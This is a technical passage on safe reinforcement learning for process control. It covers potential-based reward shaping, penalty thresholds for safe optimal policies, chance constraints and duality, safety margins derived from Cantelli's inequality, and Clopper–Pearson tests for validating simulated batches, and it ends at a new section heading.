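The loop test needs care when $\gamma<1$, because potential-based terms around a loop need not sum to zero. *Reward Machines* (2020) has an example in which an agent must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations, with $\gamma=0.9$. The shaping gives the agent a reward of 0.1 for every step it waits with the coffee in hand. Waiting still gains nothing overall, because an agent that waits forever receives a discounted total of $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$, the same shaping reward it would get for ending the task immediately.

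The penalty depends only on the state the process reaches, $x'$. For any $\gamma$, it could therefore equal $\gamma\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$ for every pair of states only if $\Phi$ were constant. The penalty would then be the same in safe and unsafe states.

For a batch, it is easier to compare whole trajectories, because time only runs forward and a trajectory can't form a loop if the potential depends on the interval as well as the concentrations. Potential-based shaping adds the same total to every batch with the same starting state, while a penalty subtracts more from batches that break the limits.

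If a designer made the penalty potential-based by setting $\Phi(x)=-\kappa\,\|[g(x)]_+\|$, a violation would not lower the total reward in the nitrate example without discounting. The reward would fall by 2.5 when nitrate reached 820 and rise by 2.5 when it came back down. If a batch stayed at 820 to the end, the 2.5 would be added back in the last step, where the potential has to be zero. The coffee example has the same difficulty, because potential-based shaping gives every ending a potential of zero and so cannot mark one as worse than another. Breaking a decoration ends the task, so an agent that breaks one with the coffee in hand receives a shaping reward of 1.

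The bicycle's bonus and the safety penalty both fail the loop test. The bonus has a positive sum around the loop, so it rewards the policy for repeating it, while the penalty's negative sum discourages this. A policy that can end the task early, for instance by crashing, can still avoid penalties in that unwanted way, but fixed-length batches prevent it.

Mowbray and colleagues draw the same distinction in their lutein paper. They describe classical reward shaping as a search for "policy invariant" changes that help training, and their own penalty as a "policy varying" change that makes the policy satisfy the constraints. They still present their method as closely connected to reward shaping because both adjust the reward through a few free parameters, which in their method are the margin multipliers, one per limit. The theorem's guarantee does not cover their method, so whether the new optimum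 is the right one depends on the penalty's form and weight and on the safety margins.

### What changes when the dynamics are fixed

An engineer usually has one plant in mind, not every possible one, so the requirement that shaping work for all dynamics may seem too strict. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward keep the optimal policies when the dynamics stay fixed. Their result covers finite sets of states and actions. A new reward $R'$ has the same optimal policies as $R$ if and only if some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

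$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(x,u,X')+\gamma\Psi(X')\big]\le\Psi(x)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R$. Here $X'$ is the random next state, and $\Psi(x)$ is the best expected return from $x$ under the new reward. Let $V^*(x)$ be the best expected return under the old one. Potential-based shaping is then the special case $\Psi=V^*-\Phi$.

Some safety penalties meet this condition. If the optimal actions never risk a violation, the penalty leaves their returns unchanged and can only lower the returns of other actions, so $\Psi=V^*$ satisfies the condition. Such a penalty is harmless but unnecessary. The reactor's most profitable policy breaks the limits, so the penalty has to violate the condition to change which policy is optimal.

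Some changes in the larger class are harmless only under particular dynamics, which is a problem for anyone who trains on a learned model. The class includes any rearrangement of the reward among possible next states that keeps the average for each state and action the same, and that average depends on the dynamics. Suppose the model predicts that one fill target overflows the tank in 5% of fills. A penalty of 20 per overflow then averages 1 per fill, so it is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 1 for choosing that target. If the plant actually overflows in 15% of fills, the overflow penalty averages 3 per fill, but the fixed penalty is still 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever two sets of dynamics differ, a rearrangement that is harmless under one can produce any expected rewards under the other.

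Potential-based shaping does not have this problem. The telescoping sum contains no transition probabilities, so a potential that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged on the learned model also leaves it unchanged on the plant. The ranking on the learned model may still be wrong, but the shaping adds no error to it.

### Adding a potential to a penalised reward

The theorem holds for any original reward, including one that already contains a penalty, so a designer can keep the penalty and add a potential-based term to speed up training. The added term doesn't change the balance that the penalty sets between product and safety. Suppose one policy makes product worth 12 and incurs an average penalty of 3, while a more cautious one makes product worth 10 and incurs 0.5. Their penalised returns are 9 and 9.5. If the potential at the start is 4, shaping lowers both by 4, to 5 and 5.5, and the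 cautious policy still leads by 0.5.

A sensible potential for the reactor would fall as nitrate approached its ceiling. The policy would then get a negative signal an interval or two before a violation, and an offsetting positive signal if nitrate came down again. In theory the ideal potential is $V^*$ for the penalised reward. With deterministic dynamics, every optimal action then has a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action has a lower one, so the algorithm can identify a good action from a single step. $V^*$ is unknown before training, but a rough estimate may be enough. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time and each step has a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

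Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what the potential does during training. Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state and acting as well as possible afterwards. Consider one learner that receives shaping rewards, and another that receives none but starts with $\Phi(x)$ added to every Q-value in state $x$. After a step with reward $r$, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

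$$r+\gamma\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)+\gamma\max_{u'}Q(x',u')-Q(x,u).$$

The second learner has the potentials in its initial Q-values instead of its reward, but the correction at each update is the same. The two Q-tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(x)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action has the highest Q-value. Given the same experience, the two learners choose actions with the same probabilities, so the shaping is equivalent to starting with different Q-values.

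Poor initial Q-values can slow training considerably. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the ideal potential $V^*$ on a 25-by-25 grid. Training converged quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Starting at 1 made every untried action look better than the optimal one, so the agent had to try them all. Starting at −1 could make the agent settle on whichever poor action it tried first.

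As Bahrpeyma cautions, the equivalence with a starting guess does not automatically extend to neural networks, which both process-control teams used. In a policy-gradient method that weights each action by the rewards that follow it, the shaping terms from interval $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(x_t)$. The potential instead acts as a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return to reduce noise, and the average gradient stays the same. Mowbray and colleagues already train a value function, which serves much the same purpose, so a hand-made potential would probably help them less.

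With continuous states, a small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward if the potential is positive and $\gamma<1$. At a potential of 100 and $\gamma=0.99$, for example, the shaping reward is negative unless the next state's potential is at least 1.01 higher. Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of the episode. The last step then receives a different correction from the rest, and they warn that the method is less suitable for short episodes, which would include batches of six or twelve intervals.

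## When a finite penalty makes the best policy safe, and when none does

A penalty can change the optimal policy and still produce the wrong one, either because the new policy breaks the limits or because it gives up more reward than safety requires. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that any large enough penalty on failure gives the right policy if failure must never happen and the dynamics are deterministic. If the requirement allows a small risk of failure, as a chance constraint does, there may be no penalty that gives the right policy.

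### The viability kernel

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a similar example and calls such a state irrecoverable. A penalty for hitting the wall has to influence decisions made while the car can still stop.

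The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for ever. If $\mathcal{X}_F$ is the set of failure states, the kernel is

$$\mathcal{X}_V=\{x_0:\ \text{some policy keeps } x_t\notin\mathcal{X}_F \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}.$$

At 20 metres per second, the car is in the kernel only if the wall is more than 40 metres away. A policy is safe if it never fails from any starting state in the kernel. For a reactor batch, avoiding failure for ever means avoiding it until the last interval. The kernel depends on the dynamics and on the range of actions, so a designer who knows the limits exactly may still not know the kernel.

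### The threshold penalty

Massiani and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty $p$ when the process reaches a failure state, which also ends the run. They assume that the current state and action determine the next state, that rewards are bounded, and that the process starts inside the kernel. They also assume that a process outside the kernel fails within $T_f$ steps, whatever the policy does. A fixed-length batch always meets this last condition.

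Under these assumptions there is a finite threshold $p^*$. For every penalty above it, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and earns the highest return that any safe policy can. In discrete time the threshold is

$$p^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R_U$ is the highest reward available outside the kernel, $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any action that leads to a state outside it, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside. $V_{\min}$ is the minimum of the best safe return over all states in the kernel.

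The proof compares a policy that fails with one that copies it until just before it leaves the kernel and then acts safely. Both earn the same rewards up to that point. On the step that leaves the kernel, the failing policy gains at most $R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}$ more than the safe one. Afterwards it collects at most $R_U$ per step until it fails and incurs the penalty, while the safe policy earns at least $V_{\min}$. If the penalty exceeds $p^*$, the failing policy is always worse. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so it does not affect their ranking, and the best of them is optimal. A larger penalty does not change this optimum, but it can make training harder, as it did for the noisy tank.

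Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the lowest safe value is 0 and failure takes at most five steps. Then $R_U=R_{\text{out}}=1$ and $R_{\text{in}}=V_{\min}=0$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bracket is $4.69+1.11=5.80$, and dividing by $0.9^5$ gives a threshold of about 9.8. With $\gamma=0.5$, the bracket falls to 3.97, but a penalty five steps away is discounted to 1/32 of its size, so the threshold rises to 127.

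| Discount factor | Threshold if failure takes up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 127 | 4,095 |

Short-sighted agents therefore need far larger penalties, especially when failure takes a long time to occur. Placing the penalty as early as possible on the path to failure also helps.

Thomas and colleagues derived a similar bound independently for control with a learned model. In their version, a failed process stays failed and pays $C$ at every later step, and safety requires

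$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max},$$

where $H$ is the largest number of steps from an unsafe action to failure. Five steps outside the kernel plus the step that leaves it make $H=6$. For $\gamma=0.9$ this gives $C>0.88$, which is equivalent to a single charge of about 8.8. The threshold of 9.8 is higher by exactly 1 because it allows the agent one more reward at the moment of failure.

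The threshold also depends on where the task gives rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When they rewarded only the target state, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, the satellite could collect reward on its way to failure, and the penalty had to be 111. A reward function that discouraged high speeds and thruster use needed a penalty of 136 because it lowered the returns of safe trajectories. A reward for product resembles the second case, since a reactor can keep making product beyond its limits.

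The formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but generally not the smallest one that works. Its inputs are hard to find because they require knowledge of the kernel. The theorem still shows that Brunke and colleagues are too pessimistic about problems of this kind when they rank penalties at the lowest level of safety. However, it applies only to exact optima. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so a large penalty outside the kernel can also distort its estimates inside. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case.

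The theorem's penalty is the same for every violation, however small, so its threshold differs from that of a linear penalty. In the noise-free tank, a linear penalty only needs a weight above 1, but a fixed penalty must exceed 10 if the target can be as high as 20, because filling to 20 gives 10 more reward than stopping at the limit.

### When the requirement allows some risk

Massiani and colleagues also give an example with one safe state and two actions, in which the agent may take a small risk. The first action keeps the agent in the safe state and earns nothing, while the second leads to failure but earns a reward of 1. Let $\theta$ be the probability of taking the second action, treated as a single choice, and let $\gamma=0.1$. The reward and the failure both arrive one step later, so the discounted reward and the discounted risk are both $0.1\,\theta$. If the discounted risk must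 not exceed 0.01, the best policy takes the second action with probability 0.1.

Now replace the risk limit with a penalty $p$, which arrives one step after the failure. The agent maximises

$$0.1\,\theta-0.01\,p\,\theta=0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1\,p).$$

If $p$ is below 10, the objective grows with $\theta$, so the agent always fails. If $p$ is above 10, the agent takes no risk, even though some is allowed. At exactly 10, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 scores zero, so the objective does not favor 0.1 over any other value. These results would be the same with a risk limit of 0.02 or 0.05, because the limit does not appear in the objective.

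The best policy in this example is random, but the difficulty also arises when the policy must be deterministic. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018), a paper on planning under chance constraints, describes a choice between three actions in which the permitted probability of failure is 0.004 times the expected reward. The best permitted action is $a_2$. With a penalty of $M$ for each failure, however, the agent chooses $a_3$, which is too risky, if $M$ is below 125 and $a_1$ if $M$ is above 125, so it never chooses $a_2$. The following illustrative numbers produce this pattern.

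| Action | Reward | Failure probability | Permitted probability | Score at M = 50 | Score at M = 125 | Score at M = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5 | 0% | 2% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a₂ | 6 | 2% | 2.4% | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| a₃ | 15 | 8% | 6% | 11 | 5 | −1 |

Action $a_2$ beats $a_1$ only if the penalty $M$ is below 50, and beats $a_3$ only if $M$ is above 150, so no penalty lets it beat both. A fixed limit of 3% would give the same result. A designer who searched over $M$ would find only the failure probabilities 8% and 0%, and might wrongly conclude that nothing in between was available.

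### Why strong duality does not help

Such examples are consistent with strong duality, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved for a broad class of policies. Strong duality equates only the optimal values of the constrained and Lagrangian problems, so solving the Lagrangian problem may not give a designer the policy they need.

If the policy can choose at random among the same three actions, with a fixed limit of 3%, the best policy takes $a_3$ with probability 0.375 and $a_1$ otherwise. It fails in exactly 3% of runs and earns 8.75 on average. The Lagrangian version adds $M$ times the permitted risk to the best penalised score at each $M$. The lowest total is $5+125\times0.03=8.75$, at $M=125$. The two values match, so strong duality holds. But at $M=125$, $a_1$, $a_3$ and every mixture of the two all score 5, so maximising the penalised score does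 not determine the right mixture.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this situation is common. At the right weights, every optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalised problem, but the penalised problem may have many other optimal policies. At least one of its optimal policies is always deterministic, so when the constrained problem has only random optimal policies, as it often does, the penalised problem must have a tie between these and a deterministic policy.

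Their example is an agent that moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of the first two and as much of the remaining time as possible at the third. If the agent gets a weighted reward for time at each place, it neglects at least one of the first two unless all the weights are equal. With equal weights, every policy scores the same. The penalised problem gives the right policy only when its optimum is unique.

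Ayton and Williams look only for deterministic policies because randomized ones are difficult to execute reliably and to repeat. With that restriction, the best policy under the 3% limit is $a_2$, which earns 6. The Lagrangian value is still 8.75, so strong duality fails.

Strong duality can also fail when the dynamics are uncertain. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, consider problems in which the limit must hold under the worst dynamics in a given set, and the reward is also judged by its worst case. They construct an example with two states, two actions and one uncertain transition probability in which the primal and dual optimal values differ. So a designer who guards against errors in a learned model in this way cannot assume strong duality.

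A penalty like P3O's does give the right mixture. If it applies to the amount by which the policy's overall failure probability exceeds 3%, any weight above 125 makes the 37.5% mixture optimal. However, the simulator can't subtract this penalty from a single rollout's reward, as it can with a penalty for each failure.

### How far continuous actions and noise help

The counterexamples have only a few actions, but a reactor has continuous settings and random outcomes, both of which can make the weight easier to tune. Without noise, the tank's best policy under a linear penalty also switches abruptly, at a weight of 1. With noise, the best policy overflows with probability $1/\kappa$, which changes smoothly with the weight $\kappa$. The penalised objective is strictly concave in the target, so it has a single optimum, and a designer can reach any required risk below 100% by tuning the weight.

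This depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the designer instead charges a fixed amount $M$ for each overflow, and the controller can choose any target up to 20. The objective is

$$u-M\,\mathbb{P}(u+w>10).$$

At $M=4.85$, the target of 9.18, which gives a 5% risk, is again only a local optimum. It scores 8.94, while a target of 20 scores 15.15. The target of 20 remains the best until $M$ rises to about 11.25. The best target then drops to about 8.95, where only 1.8% of fills overflow. No value of $M$ makes a policy with a 5% risk optimal, even though the action is continuous and the noise is normal.

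A graph of each policy's reward (vertical axis) against its probability of failure (horizontal axis) shows why. For a given $M$, policies with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope $M$, and the optimal policy is on the highest such line that touches any point. If the upper boundary of the points has a dent, the policies inside it are never on the highest line, so no value of $M$ makes them optimal. In the tank, the dent runs from a 1.8% to a 100% probability of failure, and action $a_2$ lies in a similar dent between $a_1$ and $a_3$. Limiting the tank's target to 13 would shrink the dent enough for $M=4.85$ to give a 5% risk.

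The process-control penalties, like the linear penalty, grow with the size of the violation, which discourages very large violations. But a reactor's dynamics are nonlinear, and its requirement covers several limits over a whole batch, so its graph may have dents, and tuning $\kappa$ may not reach every level of risk.

Noise also changes what a very large penalty achieves. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks with random dynamics that end in either a goal or a failure. They prove that a policy minimises the probability of failure if the penalty exceeds

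$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

Here $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of the task, and $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. With rewards that span a range of 1, $D=12$ and $C=0.05$, the penalty has to exceed 240. The resulting policy takes the lowest possible risk, however much reward it loses, even if a risk of 5% is permitted. The formula requires $C$ to be positive. In the tank, two nearly equal targets have nearly equal overflow probabilities, so $C$ is zero and no finite threshold exists. Raising the penalty keeps lowering the target.

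Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random dynamics, but it does not provide a usable penalty. They call an action safe if the lowest achievable probability of eventual failure after it is below $p$. They assume that any other action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The required penalty has $q\gamma^H-p$ in its denominator, which must be positive. But $q$ cannot exceed $p$, as they note, so with $\gamma<1$ the denominator is negative. The extension fails because a "safe" action can also lead to failure, so raising the penalty lowers its value too.

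Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to random disturbances if some policy can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. No policy can do this in a tank with normally distributed noise. When no policy can avoid failure for certain, they expect penalising failure to produce policies that are not optimal for the task, and they recommend an explicit limit on the risk of failure instead.

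Randomness in the policy has a similar effect. Many training algorithms reward the policy for entropy so that it keeps trying different actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty is exact in that case, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. With an entropy weight of 1 and two actions, an unsafe action that scores 5 less than the safe one still has a probability of 0.7%. Doubling the entropy weight raises this to 7.6%. A large enough penalty can make these probabilities as small as the designer likes. Above some finite penalty, the most probable action in each state is safe, so an engineer can train the random policy and deploy its most probable actions. This result again assumes deterministic dynamics.

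To meet a 5% chance constraint, the designer therefore has to adjust something besides the weight, such as the point at which the penalty starts. In the noisy tank with a linear penalty, a weight of 10 gives an overflow probability of 10% if the penalty starts at the true limit. If it starts at 9.82 instead, the best target falls by the same 0.18, to 9.18, and the probability is 5%. A fixed penalty of 20 per overflow gives a probability of only 0.9% when it starts at the true limit, so it would have to start at about 10.36, above that limit, to raise the probability to 5%. A safety margin can only tighten a limit, so it cannot correct a penalty that is stricter than the constraint requires.

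## From a required probability to a safety margin, and how to check it

With normal noise, one limit and one fill, the tank's average level must stay 0.82 below the limit. A reactor has several limits and many intervals, and its concentrations follow no standard distribution. Process-control engineers therefore either derive a margin from inequalities that hold for any distribution, or measure one in simulated batches. Both methods give only a first estimate, which the designer must adjust and check.

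### Splitting the joint requirement

By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\bigcup_i Z_i\Big)\le\sum_i \mathbb{P}(Z_i).$$

Let each $Z_i$ be the failure of one limit in one interval. If each $Z_i$ has probability at most $\iota_i$, and the $\iota_i$ sum to at most $\alpha$, the joint requirement holds regardless of how the failures depend on one another.

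Divided equally among the phycocyanin reactor's 24 combinations of limit and interval, a total risk of 5% allows each a 0.21% risk. If the failures were independent, 4.9% of batches would contain at least one, nearly the full 5% allowed. If they all occurred in the same batches, only 0.21% of batches would fail, and the policy would give up product to be safer than required.

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) explains that the shares can differ, provided their sum stays within the permitted risk. In *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems*, Priore and Oishi (2023) plan a spacecraft docking with 32 conditions over five time steps and a total risk of 15%. Their optimiser chooses the shares together with the thrusts. It can give a tiny share to a condition that the spacecraft is unlikely to break, leaving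 more risk for the conditions that use fuel to meet.

### A margin for any distribution

Each separate requirement now concerns one limit at one time. Let the level $x$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $m$ be the distance from the mean up to the limit. If $x$ is at least $m$ above its mean, then $(x-\mu+s)^2\ge(m+s)^2$ for any $s\ge0$. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a threshold by its average divided by the threshold, so

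$$\mathbb{P}(x-\mu\ge m)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu+s)^2]}{(m+s)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{(m+s)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s=\sigma^2/m$, which gives the Cantelli inequality:

$$\mathbb{P}(x-\mu\ge m)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m^2}.$$

Setting this bound equal to the permitted risk $\iota$ and solving for $m$ gives the margin

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota}{\iota}}\;\sigma.$$

For the tank, $\iota=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.5$, so the factor is 4.36 and the margin is 2.18. If the designer knows that the noise is normal, a margin of 0.82 is enough. With normal noise and the wider margin, only about one fill in 150,000 would overflow.

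The Cantelli margin is wide because it has to hold for the worst noise with a given mean and variance. Suppose the noise is +2.18 in 5% of fills and −0.115 in the rest. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, and a target of 7.82 puts exactly 5% of fills at the limit. *Stability for Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2014) relies on a theorem that the factor is exact for that worst case. A designer who wants a smaller margin therefore has to know more about the noise than its mean and variance.

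Priore and Oishi assume that the distribution has a single peak. The probability of exceeding the mean by $f$ standard deviations is then at most $4/(9(f^2+1))$ for any $f$ above about 1.29, which reduces the tank's margin to 1.40. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) can use the normal factor because its system is linear and the only randomness is a normally distributed action. A bioreactor's dynamics are nonlinear, so its concentrations may not be normally distributed even if its growth parameters are.

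| Permitted risk ι | Any distribution | Single peak | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.033% | 55 | 37 | 3.4 |

The table gives the margin in standard deviations. When the risk $\iota$ is already small, reducing it further makes the general factor grow as $1/\sqrt{\iota}$ but barely raises the normal factor. *An MPC approach to output-feedback control of stochastic linear discrete-time systems* (Farina, Giulioni and colleagues, 2014) gives both formulas, although one remark mistakenly calls the general factor the smaller one. *A software framework for stochastic model predictive control of nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2024) offers a choice of factors for different assumptions and warns that the general one is usually conservative.

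Many limits involve several concentrations at once. In the lutein reactor, for example, lutein must not exceed 1.67 times the biomass, or $c_L-1.67\,c_X\le0$. Any linear limit has the form $A_j^\top x\le b_j$, and the relevant spread is the standard deviation of $A_j^\top x$. If $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance matrix of the state, the margin for limit $j$ at time $t$ is

$$m_{j,t}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota_j}{\iota_j}}\,\sqrt{A_j^\top\Sigma_tA_j}.$$

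Mowbray and colleagues take $\Sigma_t$ from the Gaussian process, which predicts a separate variance for each concentration. The standard deviation for the lutein limit is then $\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+1.67^2\sigma_X^2}$. They can therefore estimate the margins without a round of simulation, but nonlinear limits must first be replaced by linear approximations.

### Why the margin needs a multiplier

Mowbray and colleagues require all three of their limits to hold with probability 99.9%. They divide the remaining risk of 0.001 equally among the limits, which gives $\iota=0.00033$ for each and a factor of about 55. One limit keeps biomass below 2.6 grams per litre. If the predicted standard deviation were above 0.047, a margin of 55 standard deviations would put the tightened ceiling below zero, and no policy could satisfy it. For a normal distribution, the factor would be 3.4, and the margin at a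 standard deviation of 0.047 would be about 0.16.

They therefore scale the margin for each limit by a multiplier $\xi_j$ between 0 and 1:

$$A_j^\top\bar{x}_t+\xi_j\,m_{j,t}-b_j\le0,$$

where $\bar{x}_t$ is the average state. A multiplier of 1 keeps the full Cantelli margin, 0 removes it, and about 0.06 reduces it to the normal one. An outer search, which a later section describes, chooses the multipliers.

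The penalty adds to the excess because it applies to the state in each simulated batch, which already varies, whereas the derivation places the margin between the limit and the average state. For the tank, a linear penalty with weight 20 that starts at 7.82 gives a best target of 7.00, at which 5% of fills exceed 7.82, so the designer has allowed for the noise twice. The right multiplier therefore depends on the penalty weight as well as on the noise. A weight of 20 gives the required 5% overflow with a multiplier of 0, while a weight of 10 needs a multiplier of about 0.08.

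### The missing division over time

Mowbray and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the three limits but not among the six intervals. They use Boole's inequality to allow each limit a probability of 0.00033 of being violated at least once during the batch, but their Cantelli margin applies that bound to each interval separately. Together, the two inequalities guarantee only that the total risk is at most 0.6%, six times the permitted 0.1%.

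The derivation they follow, from *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (Paulson, Buehler and colleagues, 2015), has a different requirement. All limits must hold together at each time step, and each step has its own risk allowance, so it is enough to divide the risk among the limits. If the requirement covers the whole batch, the risk must also be divided over time, as Priore and Oishi do. For the lutein reactor, this would raise the general factor from 55 to 134, but the normal factor only from 3.4 to 3.9.

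The gap matters most when the margins are not already larger than necessary. Suppose a machine fills six tanks in a row, with independent normal noise and a margin of 0.82 on each fill. Each fill stays below the limit with probability 95%, but all six do so in only 74% of runs. Dividing the 5% risk by six widens the margin to 1.20, and all six fills then stay below the limit in about 95% of runs.

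The full Cantelli margin is usually wide enough to hide the gap. But once a multiplier shrinks it, neither inequality guarantees anything, and the evidence for safety has to come from counting failures over whole batches.

### Margins measured in simulation

Petsagkourakis and colleagues measure their margins in simulation instead of deriving them. They first train a policy with no margins and run it through 1,000 simulated batches. For each limit and each interval, they then set the margin to the distance from the average of the 1,000 values of $g_j$ up to a high quantile, such as the value that 95% of them stay below.

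For the tank with normal noise, this gives a margin of about 0.82, as before. If the noise had the same standard deviation but a long upper tail, like an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, the margin would be about 1.00. If the long tail pointed downwards, it would be about 0.47. The Cantelli margin is 2.18 in all three cases, because it depends only on the standard deviation.

A quantile estimated from samples can easily fall below the true one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a slightly higher value, the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of $n$ sampled errors. For 1,000 samples and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 951st smallest. A new error is then at or below that value with probability at least 95%, whatever the error distribution. This probability is over the draw of the samples as well as the new error. A 95% guarantee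 requires at least 19 samples, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999. Each sampled value in the paper bounds the model's error over a whole trajectory, so one quantile covers every time step.

The margins in the phycocyanin study apply to each limit and interval separately, so the problem of the six fills also arises here. They are also based on how the concentrations vary under a policy with no margins. The retrained policy runs the reactor differently, so the concentrations may vary more or less than before. Petsagkourakis and colleagues handle both problems by scaling the measured margins with one multiplier per limit, which plays the same role as $\xi_j$, and by checking the retrained policy.

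### Counting the batches that fail

To check a policy, the designer runs it through $n$ simulated batches and counts the $k$ batches that violate any limit at any time. Petsagkourakis and colleagues take the largest value of $g_j$ over all limits and intervals in a batch, which is positive exactly when the batch violates a limit. The count tests the joint requirement directly, so its validity doesn't depend on how the designer chose the margins. When a run can end early, a policy could avoid violations by stopping at once, so *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) also counts a run as a failure if it does not complete its task.

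The share of safe batches, $1-k/n$, is only an estimate of the true probability. If each batch fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, $k$ follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the failure probability $p_{\max}$ at which a count as low as $k$ would have only a small probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_{\max}^{\,i}(1-p_{\max})^{n-i}=\delta.$$

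The solution uses the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative function:

$$p_{\max}=\text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\;k+1,\;n-k).$$

The test gives a lower bound of $1-p_{\max}$ on the probability of a safe batch, with confidence $1-\delta$. If the designer repeated the whole test many times, the bound would exceed the true probability in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the tests. The policy passes if the bound is at least $1-\alpha$. GS and colleagues explain that $\alpha$ is the risk that the designer accepts in operation, and $\delta$ is the risk that the test gives a misleading result.

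If no batch fails, the equation reduces to $(1-p_{\max})^n=\delta$, and the lower bound is $\delta^{1/n}$. At 95% confidence, 500 clean runs support a probability of at least 99.4%. Supporting 99.9% requires 2,995 clean runs, but Mowbray and colleagues validated their 99.9% requirement with 500. The simpler normal approximation would give a margin of error of zero after 500 clean runs, so GS and colleagues reject it for safety tests.

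The formula in both process-control papers has $\delta$ where the standard one has $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, and with the usual inverse beta function, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 99.99% for 500 runs without a failure, instead of 99.4%. For 30 failures in 1,000 batches, it gives almost 98%, which is above the observed success rate of 97%. The correct bound is about 96%. The error may be only in the printed formula, because the bounds that Mowbray and colleagues report for their benchmark controllers are below the observed success rates.

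The number of batches needed grows quickly with the required probability. At 95% confidence, the smallest numbers are:

| Required probability | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes comparatively few extra runs, increasing the number of clean runs needed from 2,995 to 4,603. The first phycocyanin experiment used 1,000 batches, 99% confidence and a required probability of 99%, so a policy can fail in at most two batches and still pass.

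A small test makes it hard for a good policy to pass. If the requirement is 95% and a policy's true probability is 97%, the policy has only a 17% chance of getting through 59 batches without a failure. A test with 1,000 batches allows 38 failures at the same confidence, and the policy passes it about 94% of the time. With the smaller test, the designer would often widen the margins of a policy that was already safe enough.

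The designer must fix the number of batches before seeing the results. Suppose someone runs 59 batches and passes the policy if none fail, but after exactly one failure extends the test to 93 batches and passes the policy if no more fail. A policy whose true probability is exactly 95% then passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The batches must also be independent, so each needs its own starting concentrations, growth parameters and noise. Five batches for each of 100 sets of growth parameters are not equivalent to 500 independent batches.

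The confidence level accounts only for random variation in the simulated draws, not for errors in the simulator. GS and colleagues partly address these errors by repeating the count at many levels of added sensor and actuator noise.

### When the same rollouts choose and certify a policy

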